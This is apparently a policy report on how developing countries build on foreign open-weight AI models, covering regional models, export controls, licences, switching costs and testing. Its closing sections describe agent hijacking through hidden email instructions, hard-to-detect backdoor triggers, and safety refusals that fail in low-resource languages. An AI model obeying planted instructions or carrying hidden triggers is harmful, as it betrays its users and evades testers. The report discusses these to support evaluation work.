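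The smaller version gained less and got worse in some subjects. Its score for general knowledge in Malay, for example, fell from 62 to 53. Regional training can apparently displace some of what a model learned earlier, and the 120-billion-parameter version seems to have had more room for both old and new knowledge.

Starting from a foreign model also had a drawback that training on more regional text could not fix. A model reads text in fragments called tokens, and its developer decides in advance how to divide words into them. AI Singapore had designed its own system for Southeast Asian languages when it pretrained from scratch. With Nemotron it kept NVIDIA's, which splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens. A Tamil document therefore uses up about five times as much of the model's reading limit, and costs about five times as much to process at a given price per token.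 The team thinks this limits how much a language can benefit from further training. It could have changed the system, but that would also have meant altering parts of the pretrained model.

This is a small example of what Cardoso and Faletto meant by development without control. The engineers understood and measured the problem but still inherited it. They have also partly given up their original aim of avoiding models with undisclosed training data, although one SEA-LION version uses Apertus, whose Swiss developers publish their training data.

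AI Singapore is the clearest case of a team that stopped pretraining from scratch after free foreign models improved. It made the change before R1 appeared, so the cause was probably the American models Llama and Gemma. The team survived the change because the state funds it and does not expect SEA-LION to earn a profit. Tan says that SEA-LION "is not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards". The engineers still practise continued pretraining, which is closer to pretraining from scratch than fine-tuning is, but if Singapore ever needs to pretrain from scratch again, its experience from 2023 will be several years old.

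### Models built on models in Indonesia, Malaysia and Chile

Other developers in the region have built on SEA-LION. Vistec, a Thai research institute, fine-tuned the first version on Thai data. In *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, Thian writes that migrant workers in Thailand have used SEA-LION to understand the law and settle legal disputes.

The largest commercial example is Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, a joint project of GoTo, which runs ride-hailing, food delivery and payment apps, and the phone company Indosat. GoTo started from SEA-LION, a model AI Singapore had built on Google's Gemma 2. According to NVIDIA's *gotocompany / gemma-2-9b-cpt-sahabatai-instruct*, the Indonesian side further trained one version on about 448,000 example questions and answers in Indonesian, 96,000 in Javanese and 98,000 in Sundanese. NVIDIA also reports that Indosat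 fine-tuned another version from Llama 3. A version with 70 billion parameters followed in June 2025, and an advertising feature in The Jakarta Post, *GoTo unveils open-source local language AI model at Bali Tech Week* (2026), announces one with 27 billion.

GoTo's existing food and taxi customers gave it a market for its AI model. DealStreetAsia's *Indonesia’s GoTo, Indosat launch updated version of AI model Sahabat-AI* reports that the model interprets searches in GoTo's food app, and that more of those searches now end in an order. The model also works inside a voice assistant for GoTo's payment app, which had 38 million monthly users, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*. That figure doesn't measure how many people used the assistant. Other developers downloaded the early models over 35,000 times, by GoTo's count. The increase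 in orders benefits GoTo commercially, but it doesn't show that a local model was necessary, since GoTo might have got the same result by using Gemma directly.

Sahabat-AI has also brought business to local computing providers. Fortune (2025) reports that Indosat hosts the model and its data in Indonesia or on users' own machines, and that its subsidiary Lintasarta rents out NVIDIA chips.

Selling a local chatbot to the public is hard because many people already use a foreign one. Indosat and Indonesia's communications ministry released a Sahabat-AI phone app in February 2026, according to *Indonesia launches Sahabat-AI app to drive local AI* (Tarre, 2026). *Pengguna AI Indonesia Terbesar di Asia Tenggara, Tapi Frekuensi Masih Rendah* (Almira, 2026) puts the number of AI users in Indonesia at 105 million, the most in Southeast Asia, though many rarely use it. Harian Jogja's *Indonesia Masuk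 Top 10 Pengguna ChatGPT Dunia* (2026) ranks the country among ChatGPT's ten largest markets.

YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate with a power and data centre business, has plenty of money and used both approaches for ILMU, which it launched in August 2025. ILMU began as a final-year project by three students at Universiti Malaya. In an interview published as w.media's *ILMU*, the university's lead researcher describes the resulting model as trained from scratch. YTL has not disclosed the cost, but The Exchange Asia's *YTL Power Unveils Ilmu, Malaysia’s First Locally Developed Large Language Model* puts the group's total AI spending, mostly on infrastructure, above 20 billion ringgit (nearly $5 billion).

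In March 2026 YTL added a model built from Nemotron with NVIDIA's engineers. *YTL AI Labs, NVIDIA Partner For New AI Model* (Kamil, 2026) reports a 23% improvement on a test of knowledge in Malay and names three companies that use ILMU models in their products. YTL presents the new model as a complement to its own, but it could also be a first step on the path AI Singapore took.

Latam-GPT, Latin America's main joint project, continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 instead of starting from scratch. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) developed it with institutions across the region and released it in February 2026. The budget was about $550,000, mainly from the regional development bank CAF and CENIA itself, which is about half Rodrigo Nogueira's lowest estimate for this kind of work. CENIA offers the model as a base for others to build on rather than as a rival to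 ChatGPT. A project of this size can teach a model more about Latin American history, law and slang, but it can't give a team the practice in pretraining that Nogueira wants Brazil to fund.

The Nigerian government's N-ATLaS model, which the Lagos company Awarri fine-tuned from Llama 3, covers Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian English. Whitehead (2026), in *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI*, reports that Benin, Kenya, Namibia and Togo have joined Nigeria and GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, to use N-ATLaS as a template for other African languages.

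### Who still pretrains from scratch

The Indian company Sarvam moved from adapting foreign models to training its own, the reverse of what AI Singapore did. It adapted Llama 2 to Hindi in late 2023, and as late as May 2025 it released a model based on one from the French company Mistral. By then the Indian government had chosen Sarvam to build a national model and promised it 4,096 NVIDIA H100 chips for six months. The result was two models trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters, which Sarvam presented in February 2026.

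If Sarvam used those chips day and night, it had nearly 18 million chip-hours, about 2,000 times what AI Singapore needed to adapt a model of similar size. That total would have covered experiments as well as the final runs, so it is an upper limit on the chip-hours the two models needed. Still, few governments in developing countries could make a similar offer to even one company.

India also funds Rishi Bal's consortium, BharatGen, which IIT Bombay leads. In September 2025 the government awarded it about 9.9 billion rupees ($110 million), 200 times Latam-GPT's budget. The model BharatGen has released is about a sixth the size of Sarvam's larger one.

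The Indian programmes show that developers can keep pretraining models while foreign ones are free, if someone else pays. They are weaker evidence that customers want the resulting models. Sarvam has won public work, including a 2025 agreement to provide voice services for the Aadhaar identity scheme, which required the data to stay on the government's own machines. A government that worries about where its data goes may buy local models even if they score lower than foreign ones. But the Aadhaar agreement came before the large models existed, so it shows demand for a local supplier of AI services rather than for a model trained from scratch.

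Vambo AI in South Africa pretrained on a much smaller scale. allAfrica reports that Chido Dzinotyiwei and Isheanesu Misi founded the company in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and that it serves individuals and businesses. *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Vambo's African-language model, MORENA, beat models from Google, Meta and Alibaba on a major language benchmark while being eight times smaller.

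That result is plausible, since Sunflower also beat much larger models at translating Ugandan languages. But Sunflower trailed badly on general knowledge, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters can store fewer facts than one with 32 billion. MORENA is probably better suited to a narrow job, such as sorting customers' messages in isiZulu, than to open-ended questions. Pretraining at this size is still within reach of a start-up.

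### Free chatbots in India

India's developers also face competition from imported AI services that they can't build on. In July 2025 the phone company Airtel began offering its customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, a paid AI search service. At the end of October Google offered 18 free months of its AI Pro plan to customers of Jio, the country's largest mobile operator. From 4 November OpenAI gave anyone in India who signed up a free year of ChatGPT Go, which normally cost 399 rupees (about $4.50) a month.

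Bal and Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan complained publicly about three months later, though other founders, such as Ankush Sabharwal of CoRover.ai, were calmer. Local companies could have lost only a little revenue directly. Before the discounts, Indians had spent about as much on ChatGPT subscriptions as 33,000 people paying $20 a month for a year. Local firms may instead have lost the chance to create a paying market, but nobody can observe that loss.

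The Competition Commission of India published a study of AI markets in October 2025, just before the largest free subscription offers. The Commission warned that newcomers could struggle if a few companies controlled the data, computing power and foundation models, and it recommended that companies audit their own AI systems. Acting against the free subscriptions would be harder, because under Indian law only a dominant company can be guilty of predatory pricing.

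Jio itself gave away calls and data for months after it entered the mobile market in September 2016, and Airtel complained to the commission. The commission dismissed the complaint in 2017, largely because a newcomer with a small share of subscribers could not be dominant. Under that precedent, Google and Perplexity would probably be safe. OpenAI is more exposed because ChatGPT had most of the Indian chatbot market in 2025. A complainant would still have to show that chatbots are a separate market from search engines and that OpenAI priced below cost to reduce competition.

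What happened after Jio's giveaway partly supports both sides of the argument about cheap imports. Within three years, several of Jio's competitors had merged, gone bankrupt or left the market. Operators then raised prices in December 2019, as people who fear dumping would expect. But Indian mobile data remained among the cheapest in the world, and the start-ups that depended on it kept most of the benefit.

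### Signs of displacement and of new business

Nobody has counted how many local AI firms have closed, shrunk or changed direction because of free foreign models, and the individual cases are hard to interpret. The most direct testimony, about the Ethiopian translation start-up Lesan, comes from people close to the company. Vietnam's VinAI sold its generative AI division to Qualcomm, the American chipmaker, in 2025. Fulcrum describes the sale as a sign of world-class research in the region. The sale also put a local team under foreign ownership, though Qualcomm may simply have offered more than VinAI could earn by itself.

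South Africa's Lelapa AI may be another firm that is changing its business, or it may just be growing. In 2024 it pretrained InkubaLM, a very small model for five African languages. *Lelapa AI Adds Voice Generation and Looks Beyond Africa* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the company is now adding synthetic speech and preparing to sell its technology outside the continent. In Sunbird's tests InkubaLM did no better than guessing on general knowledge, so Lelapa has good reason to move towards speech, where its recordings of African languages give it an advantage over larger rivals. Sunbird's download figures also support such a move.

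The evidence of new business is also anecdotal, though there is more of it. The New York Times reported, in an article quoted by Human Progress, that thousands of developers across Africa turned to Chinese models within a year, including entrepreneurs who use them for legal services in Kenya and teaching tools in Nigeria. That figure counts developers rather than firms, and some of them may have switched from another model without starting anything new. In 2025, more than 200 teams entered a competition to build applications on models such as SEA-LION, which shows interest but not revenue.

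Uganda's Crane AI Labs fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma model for Swahili that is small enough to run on a phone. Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap* quotes team member Kato as saying that running the model on a phone removes the recurring cost of cloud servers, and that this may be the only way to sustain a free consumer app in Africa. The page says the company has attracted partnerships with the phone company MTN and with Ugandan banks. Google benefits from publicising Gemma, and the partnerships may bring in little money. Still, Crane could hardly have offered these customers a phone-sized Swahili model if it had had to pretrain one.

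Most of the documented activity has been fine-tuning, and much of it depends on grants. Charities and aid agencies paid for Sunflower, and governments paid for SEA-LION and N-ATLaS. *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) describes another round of grants, for work in health, farming and justice. GoTo and YTL fund their own models with money from their other businesses. Free weights have made these projects cheaper, but few of them have had to survive on what customers pay for the model. If donors lost interest, fine-tuning work could shrink regardless of competition from Qwen or ChatGPT.

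### A study that could settle it

A researcher could learn much more by counting firms, using a list of AI start-ups in many countries that gives the year each one started, the money it raised, the layer it worked in, and the year it closed, if it did. She would have to classify each firm by what it sold before January 2025, because firms such as Sarvam move between layers, and a firm that gave up pretraining to sell apps would otherwise count as a success for apps. She should also record grants separately from investment and sales.

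Investors were pouring money into AI everywhere after January 2025, so she would also need to compare firms that faced strong competition from imported models with firms that faced little. Language separates the two groups, much as it could for Meta's translation model. On AI Singapore's tests the original Nemotron model scored 71 in Indonesian and 5 in Burmese, so a firm selling Indonesian text tools is much more exposed than one selling Burmese ones. If *A* is the number of new firms in languages that imported models handle well, and *B* the number in languages they handle badly, the estimate for each layer is

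effect = (*A* after − *A* before) − (*B* after − *B* before)

Suppose that before 2025, 10 fine-tuning firms a year started up in the well-handled languages and 10 in the others, and that these numbers then rose to 14 and 18. The effect is 4 − 8, or −4, so imports kept four fine-tuning firms a year from forming even though the total grew. Now suppose that new application firms rose from 20 to 40 a year in the well-handled languages and from 20 to 30 in the others. The effect is 20 − 10, or +10. Combining the two types of firm would show a gain of six a year and hide the loss of fine-tuning firms.

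Myanmar's civil war would distort a comparison between Burmese and Indonesian firms, so comparing languages within one country, such as Hindi and Santali in India, would be better. Languages that models handle well also tend to have richer speakers, so the researcher would have to check that the two groups were growing at similar rates before 2025. She should also repeat the comparison using 2023, when Llama became free.

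The method would not work for pretraining, because most countries have no firms that pretrain models and India has only a handful. Employment records, such as those of the people who trained the first SEA-LION, would be more useful for studying those teams.

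## Whether suppliers can cut off access, and what switching costs

Sunbird AI moved from Qwen to Gemma at a time of its choosing, because Gemma suited Ugandan users better, but a firm whose supplier suddenly cuts it off cannot choose when to switch. The damage depends on how much the firm loses and how long it needs to find a replacement, as Hirschman argued about trade. Since January 2025, the American and Chinese governments have both restricted AI exports or proposed to do so, and some developers have tightened their licences.

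### Nineteen days without Anthropic's best models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5. Customers got them back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026), an American legal institute, calls the order a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, while the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the administration revoked public access to it. Both could be right, since a company that sells online probably can't tell which customers are foreign and so would have to withdraw the model from everyone.

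The bank in the earlier example saves $100,000 a month with an AI system and needs three months to move it to another supplier. If the system had run on Fable 5, the 19-day withdrawal would have cost the bank about $63,000 in lost savings. Access would have returned long before the bank could finish moving, but on 12 June it could not have known that the withdrawal would be short. Its best option would have been to switch to an older Claude model, because the order covered only the two most advanced.

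The restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was milder. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered the model only to a small group of American companies. No foreign system broke, because nobody abroad had built on it yet, but those companies' foreign competitors had to wait for access.

Both decisions followed an executive order of 2 June that set up a "voluntary" system for reviewing new models. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, notes that the government used the system within weeks to shape the release of two of the most powerful models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, says the administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it. A ministry in Accra planning a service on an American model therefore can't read the conditions under which Washington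 might withdraw the model.

Washington could also interrupt the supply of Chinese models. Sharma reports that after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, the administration considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. If hosts became liable, a start-up in Nairobi that rents Kimi from an American hosting company could lose access even if Beijing did nothing. It could look for a host elsewhere or download the weights. Sharma doubts that an outright ban on downloads would be lawful even in the United States.

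### American limits on chips

A downloaded model still needs chips to run, and the US government has tried to limit access to those too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including nearly all developing ones. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before the caps took effect.

The caps were high compared with what most local developers used. A typical country could have imported roughly 50,000 of the leading chips of the time over three years. The 4,096 chips that India promised Sarvam would have used about 8% of that allowance, and Sunbird AI trained Sunflower on eight chips. The rule would have mattered more to countries that wanted to host very large data centres for foreign companies.

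In the same month that the rule ended, American pressure led Malaysia to retract its day-old announcement of a system running DeepSeek on Huawei chips. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei had withdrawn anything, but the United States also influences whether Malaysia can buy American chips. The Malaysian government had announced the purchase and could still cancel it. A ministry that quietly ran DeepSeek on chips it already owned would have given Washington much less to object to.

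### What China's draft would restrict

China's draft controls of 16 October 2026 would leave most AI technology freely exportable, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would ban some exports, such as AI that writes and alters malicious software by itself. Others, such as AI that helps people find security flaws, would need a licence.

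How the rules treat a model depends on how it reaches the foreign customer. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report a commerce ministry spokesman's explanation:

| How the foreign customer gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Downloads weights that are already public | No control |
| Uses an API, app or website | No control |
| Runs a small version on a phone or other device | No control |
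| Downloads a new open release that contains restricted technology | Automatic licence, almost immediate |
| Uses a restricted model on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installs a restricted model on its own servers | Export licence required |

The draft is therefore strictest about copies that Beijing could not get back. It does not restrict API access, which a developer can quickly switch off. A Brazilian bank would need an export licence to get a private copy of a closed Chinese model, but not to use the same model through an API. Whatever the ministry intends, the rules would push such customers towards the kind of access that a supplier can most easily withdraw.

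Open-weight developers have less to fear because their licences are automatic, but they must still apply before publishing, which would give officials a point at which to intervene if policy changed. The ministry also promises extra help with exports for building AI capacity among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai. Kotasthane and colleagues predicted that China would vary access by diplomatic alignment. The promise favours members without penalising other countries, though a country outside the organisation might not notice the difference. 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) also quotes the ministry as saying that it will take outdated technology off the list.

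Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register. The commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) asks them to state the technology's recipient, destination country, intended use and expected price. By 23 October DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers some models it has not released yet, both as open weights and under licence to foreign customers. The news came from a social media account linked to state television. The account said that companies could carry on selling abroad "as usual", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). State media have an interest in reassuring foreign customers, but a week is quick for an export control registration.

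Public comments closed on 15 November, and there was no news of a final list by early December. The final list could be stricter than the draft. AsiaOne also cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

### Licences that ask for more

Developers can also restrict access to a model without government involvement. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that K3 ranked third in overall intelligence on one independent index, behind two closed American models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a clause in its licence that applies to companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million in any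 12 months, it "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before using K3 commercially.

The wording affects more than large hosts. It counts all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from K3. It includes affiliates, so a small hosting firm owned by a phone company would probably need an agreement, while an independent start-up of the same size would not. It also covers "derivative works", so Indosat's subsidiary Lintasarta would have to negotiate with Moonshot before hosting a version of K3 retrained for Javanese. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

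The clause does not stop an insurer or a hospital from running K3 for its own use, but few could afford to. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes. An H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 12 chips, or 16 if the firm rents standard eight-chip servers. At $3 an hour per chip, 16 chips cost about $35,000 a month. Nearly every small firm will therefore rent K3 from a host, and most hosts need Moonshot's permission. On the day of release, Willison counted seven providers of K3 on OpenRouter, most charging the same $3 per million input tokens. Competition among hosts keeps the price of Qwen's smaller models close to cost. It may lower K3's price less, but one day's prices are not enough to tell.

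Moonshot's earlier licence terms were less demanding. *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, an entry in the software licence database ScanCode LicenseDB, classes the terms of the earlier Kimi K2 as permissive. *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, a post on the developer blog Old Zhang's AI Learning, says that Kimi K2.5's licence required only very large users to display the model's name. It also says that the licence for MiniMax's M2.7 bars all commercial use without written permission. Under those terms, a company like JibuDocs could not sell its first subscription until MiniMax gave permission.

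Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3-Max in 2025. But in July 2026 it said it would soon publish the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Even if Alibaba kept that promise, hardly any firm in a poor country could run the model, which is also true of K3.

All these changes apply only to new models. Moonshot's new licence does not change the terms for a firm in Dhaka that already uses K2, so the firm has time to decide whether K3 is worth negotiating for.

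### What a developer has to redo

If a Nigerian insurer has fine-tuned Qwen to sort claims and wants to switch to Gemma, it can reuse the most valuable part of that work, its collection of past claims labeled with the right decisions. Each model family uses its own format for training examples, with different markers for where a question ends and an answer begins, but a programmer can write a conversion script in a day or so.

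The insurer has to repeat the fine-tuning because it consists of changes to Qwen's weights, which don't work in Gemma. The computing for Sunflower's continued pretraining cost about $200, and a company sorting claims would usually spend less. At the same rate of $3 an hour per chip, AI Singapore's adaptation of the much larger Nemotron 3 would have cost about $26,000. Neither figure includes failed attempts.

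The new model may also cost more to run if it splits the user's language into more tokens, as Nemotron does with Tamil. If a Tamil publisher switched to Nemotron from a model like the first SEA-LION, its monthly bill could rise from $200 to about $1,000.

Testing a new model takes people's time. If the old model decided 92% of claims correctly, the insurer will want to know whether the new one does as well. A test on 2,000 claims would measure the new model's accuracy to within about 1.2 percentage points. If a clerk needs three minutes to work out the right decision on each claim, preparing the test takes 100 hours. The insurer can use the same claims to test every later model, so its next switch will take less work. But if a company's product writes letters or gives advice, someone has to read the new answers each time.

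The software around the model usually needs less work, since many hosting companies accept requests in the same format. But prompts tuned to one model, and systems in which the model operates other programs, need full retesting.

Changing chips is a separate job, though Sharma says engineers can adapt the model in days. The insurer may not need to change chips, because Qwen and Gemma both run on NVIDIA's. Huawei's customers could adapt their software in days if they switched to another chip supplier, but they would have to replace their hardware.

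If the insurer's engineer costs $1,000 a month, clerks cost $5 an hour and the whole job takes three months, switching costs about $3,700, most of it for the engineer's time. That is about 15% of the $25,000 JibuDocs spent on developing and maintaining its product.

A larger organisation illustrates Sharma's worry about accumulated dependence. If a team of engineers can move one system to another model in three months, a ministry with 12 systems and one such team would need three years. It could hire more engineers, but the withdrawal of a popular model would affect every ministry at once, and in a country with few AI engineers they would all be competing for the same people.

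Network equipment is much harder to replace. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment, mainly Huawei's and ZTE's, from rural US phone networks. Approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and Congress had to provide another $3 billion. Six years later the work is unfinished. A phone company has to send crews to its towers to swap the radios while keeping its customers connected.

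By contrast, in December 2025 Congress gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. The Pentagon probably had few systems that relied on DeepSeek, so the deadline reflects what lawmakers thought possible more than how long a dependent organisation would need. Even so, a phone company would need far longer than 30 days to replace its towers. A developing country that filled a data centre with one supplier's chips would be closer to the phone company's position, and it might have no funder like Congress to reimburse it.

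### How long a frozen model stays useful

When a developer stops publishing, its users' loss grows with time and depends on what other suppliers offer. Sharma puts K3 within one generation of the American frontier, which suggests a lag of months. In a hypothetical case, the best open-weight models are six months behind the best closed ones when Chinese developers stop publishing, while American open-weight models are 12 months behind and still being released.

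The cost of doing the same work elsewhere also matters. The last column of the table gives a range based on Epoch AI's estimates of how fast costs fall, which are 13-fold a year on average and 4.7-fold a year for older levels of ability.

| Time since the last release | Frozen copy's lag behind the best closed model | Lag after moving to American open weights | Price elsewhere of work that cost $100 at the start |
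|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 12 months | $100 |
| 6 months | 12 months | 12 months | $28–46 |
| 1 year | 18 months | 12 months | $8–21 |
| 2 years | 30 months | 12 months | $0.60–4.50 |

For the first six months the frozen copy is better than the American alternative, so nobody would gain by switching. After that, waiting costs more each month. Suppose each month of progress is worth $2,000 a month to the bank, and moving to American weights costs $50,000. If the bank finishes moving by the sixth month, it gains $2,000 in the next month, $4,000 in the one after, and so on. It recovers the $50,000 in seven months, a little over a year after the last Chinese release.

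This loss is slower than the one Fable 5's users faced on 12 June. It is also limited, because a firm that switches is never more than 12 months behind. That limit disappears if American developers stop publishing too, or if they deliberately hold their open models back, as OpenAI did. The bank would then have to choose between a copy that falls another month behind every month and a closed model that a government can withdraw.

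The lag hardly matters for some work. If the Nigerian insurer's model sorts 92% of claims correctly in 2026, it will still do so in 2028 as long as the claims look the same. The insurer can also retrain it on new policies and medical terms. A bank that uses a model to look for security flaws in its software is in a worse position, because attackers will be using newer models to look for the same flaws.

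Running a frozen copy of a model eventually costs the insurer more than using an API. Suppose its server costs $1,460 a month and the same work would cost $2,000 through an API. At Epoch's rates of price decline, the API becomes cheaper than the server within three months, and after a year it costs between $154 and $426 a month. An insurer that could still download new models would cut its own costs by running a smaller one that did the same job on a cheaper machine. With a frozen copy, the insurer is by then paying $1,000–1,300 a month more than it would through the API, but nobody can switch its model off.

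## Who can test the imported models

The Nigerian insurer can test whether a new model sorts claims as well as its old one by running both on 2,000 past claims. Testing is harder for a health ministry. Suppose Uganda's health ministry wants a free model to answer pregnant women's questions in Luganda. It has no file of correct answers, a bad answer could be fatal, and women will ask questions that no official thought of. The model's developer has probably tested few of those questions, and hardly any in Luganda.

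### What the ministry would need to know

The ministry would first test accuracy, which requires Luganda questions about pregnancy, answers that Ugandan midwives agree on, and people who can judge replies several sentences long. Translating an English medical exam would be quicker, but the exam may assume that every patient can get an ultrasound scan.

A model that answers factual questions correctly can still behave dangerously. Testers would check whether it tells a bleeding woman to go to a clinic at once, whether it indicates when it can't interpret a message, and whether it refuses requests for help in hurting someone. They would have to test in Luganda, because a model that refuses a request in English may comply in another language.

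Political bias can also vary with the language of the question. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Those results don't show how it answers in Luganda. American testers also ask mostly about subjects that are sensitive in Beijing, while Ugandans may care more about how a model describes their own elections and land disputes. If the Hindustan Times commentators were right that censorship depends on who hosts a model, the ministry should test the copy on its own server.

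Security tests cover at least two dangers, agent hijacking and backdoors. If a model can read email and act on it, an attacker may hijack it by hiding instructions in a message. Testers can measure this risk by attempting the attack. Backdoors are much harder to find, since a tester who doesn't know the trigger phrase can try a million others and see nothing wrong. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. The committee has a reason to stress the danger because it wants an American alternative to those models, but the difficulty of detection is real and applies to American models too.

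### Anyone can test, and nobody has to

Open weights remove one obstacle to all this work, the need for the developer's permission. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. Makerere University could do the same. It could also repeat a test on the same model a year later, whereas the owner of a closed model can change it at any time. It could examine the numbers inside the model as well as its answers, though researchers can't yet certify a model as safe that way.

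Testers of closed models depend on the owner for access. CAISI tested versions of the leading American models with some safeguards turned off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do, but a Ugandan lecturer with an ordinary API account can test only the public version.

But free models also make testing less likely. A ministry that buys a system can require the seller to prove that it works. In the United States, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, has an agreement with the government's purchasing agency to support evaluation at the purchasing stage. A ministry that downloads a free model has no contract in which to demand tests, no seller in Kampala to run them, and no budget for someone else to do it. Because the model comes with impressive scores, mostly from English tests, an official may reasonably assume that somebody has checked it.

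Scores on public tests can mislead even about English. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Developers may train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, because the questions are on the internet. A university in Kampala that writes its own questions and doesn't publish them has a test that neither Z.ai nor CAISI can supply.

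### Accuracy in African languages

The best-known public test for African languages is IrokoBench, which Adelani, Ojo and colleagues published in 2025. Human translators translated questions on general knowledge, mathematics and logical inference into 17 languages, including Luganda, Swahili and Kinyarwanda. The researchers tested ten open models and six closed ones on them. The best open model, Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, reached 63% of GPT-4o's performance. Translating the questions into English first helped the larger English-centred models, which suggests that their errors often came from poor comprehension of the African languages rather than gaps in knowledge.

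Developers have since replaced both of those models. GPT-4o far outscored Qwen 3 in Sunbird AI's later test of general knowledge, which is consistent with the earlier result, and AI Singapore's results for Nemotron 3 show how much scores vary between languages. These tests don't provide a current score for the model the Ugandan ministry is considering. But IrokoBench's questions are public, so a student could run a new Qwen model on the Luganda set in an afternoon.

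That would still give the ministry little information about how well a model answers questions about pregnancy. The knowledge questions cover five school and university subjects, including international law and microeconomics. There are 500 in each language, so a score near 50% is accurate only to within about 4.4 percentage points, and a model that gets 52% may be no better than one that gets 49%. The questions are multiple choice, so a good score doesn't show that the model writes clear Luganda. Later models may also have been trained on the questions.

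### Safety behaviour outside English

In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach tested GPT-4 with the same 520 harmful requests in English and in several languages with little written text online. GPT-4 gave harmful help with fewer than 1% of the requests in English and about half of those in the worst-affected language. Developers do most of their safety training in English, and its effects carry over unevenly to other languages.

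A broader test followed in 2025, when Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint exercise with government testers from Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. They translated more than 6,000 prompts for a test covering ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu, and ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get a model to break its rules. The models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm.

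The exercise also found that reliability varied when a language model graded the answers instead of a person. This matters because automatic grading makes large tests cheap. Suppose a model gives 600 answers in Luganda and 30 of them are unsafe. If the automatic grader catches 20 of the 30 and wrongly flags a tenth of the other 570, it flags 77 answers in total. The ministry would see an unsafe rate of 13% instead of the true 5%, and ten unsafe answers would still go undetected, so someone who reads Luganda has to check the grading.

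A test in Swahili doesn't cover Kampala well, because most people there don't use Swahili at home. Neither model tested was Chinese, so the exercise provides no direct evidence about Qwen or DeepSeek. A model with poor Luganda may be fairly harmless because its answers are useless. Once a team such as Sunbird AI has improved its Luganda, it can also give useful answers to harmful requests, so it needs new safety tests.

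### What CAISI measures

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is one of the most detailed public tests of a Chinese open-weight model. Z.ai released the model on 16 June, and CAISI dated its report 8 July. The testers first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set up the model correctly. They then compared it with American models on a mix of public and private tests.

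| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public software test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Private software test (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Exploiting known software flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. The science scores alone suggest almost no gap, but the private software test suggests a large one. A ministry that looked up only one public score could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

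The results on security and safeguards were mixed. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, though attacks that CAISI's software developed specifically for it were more successful. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about computer attacks, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building such attacks without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

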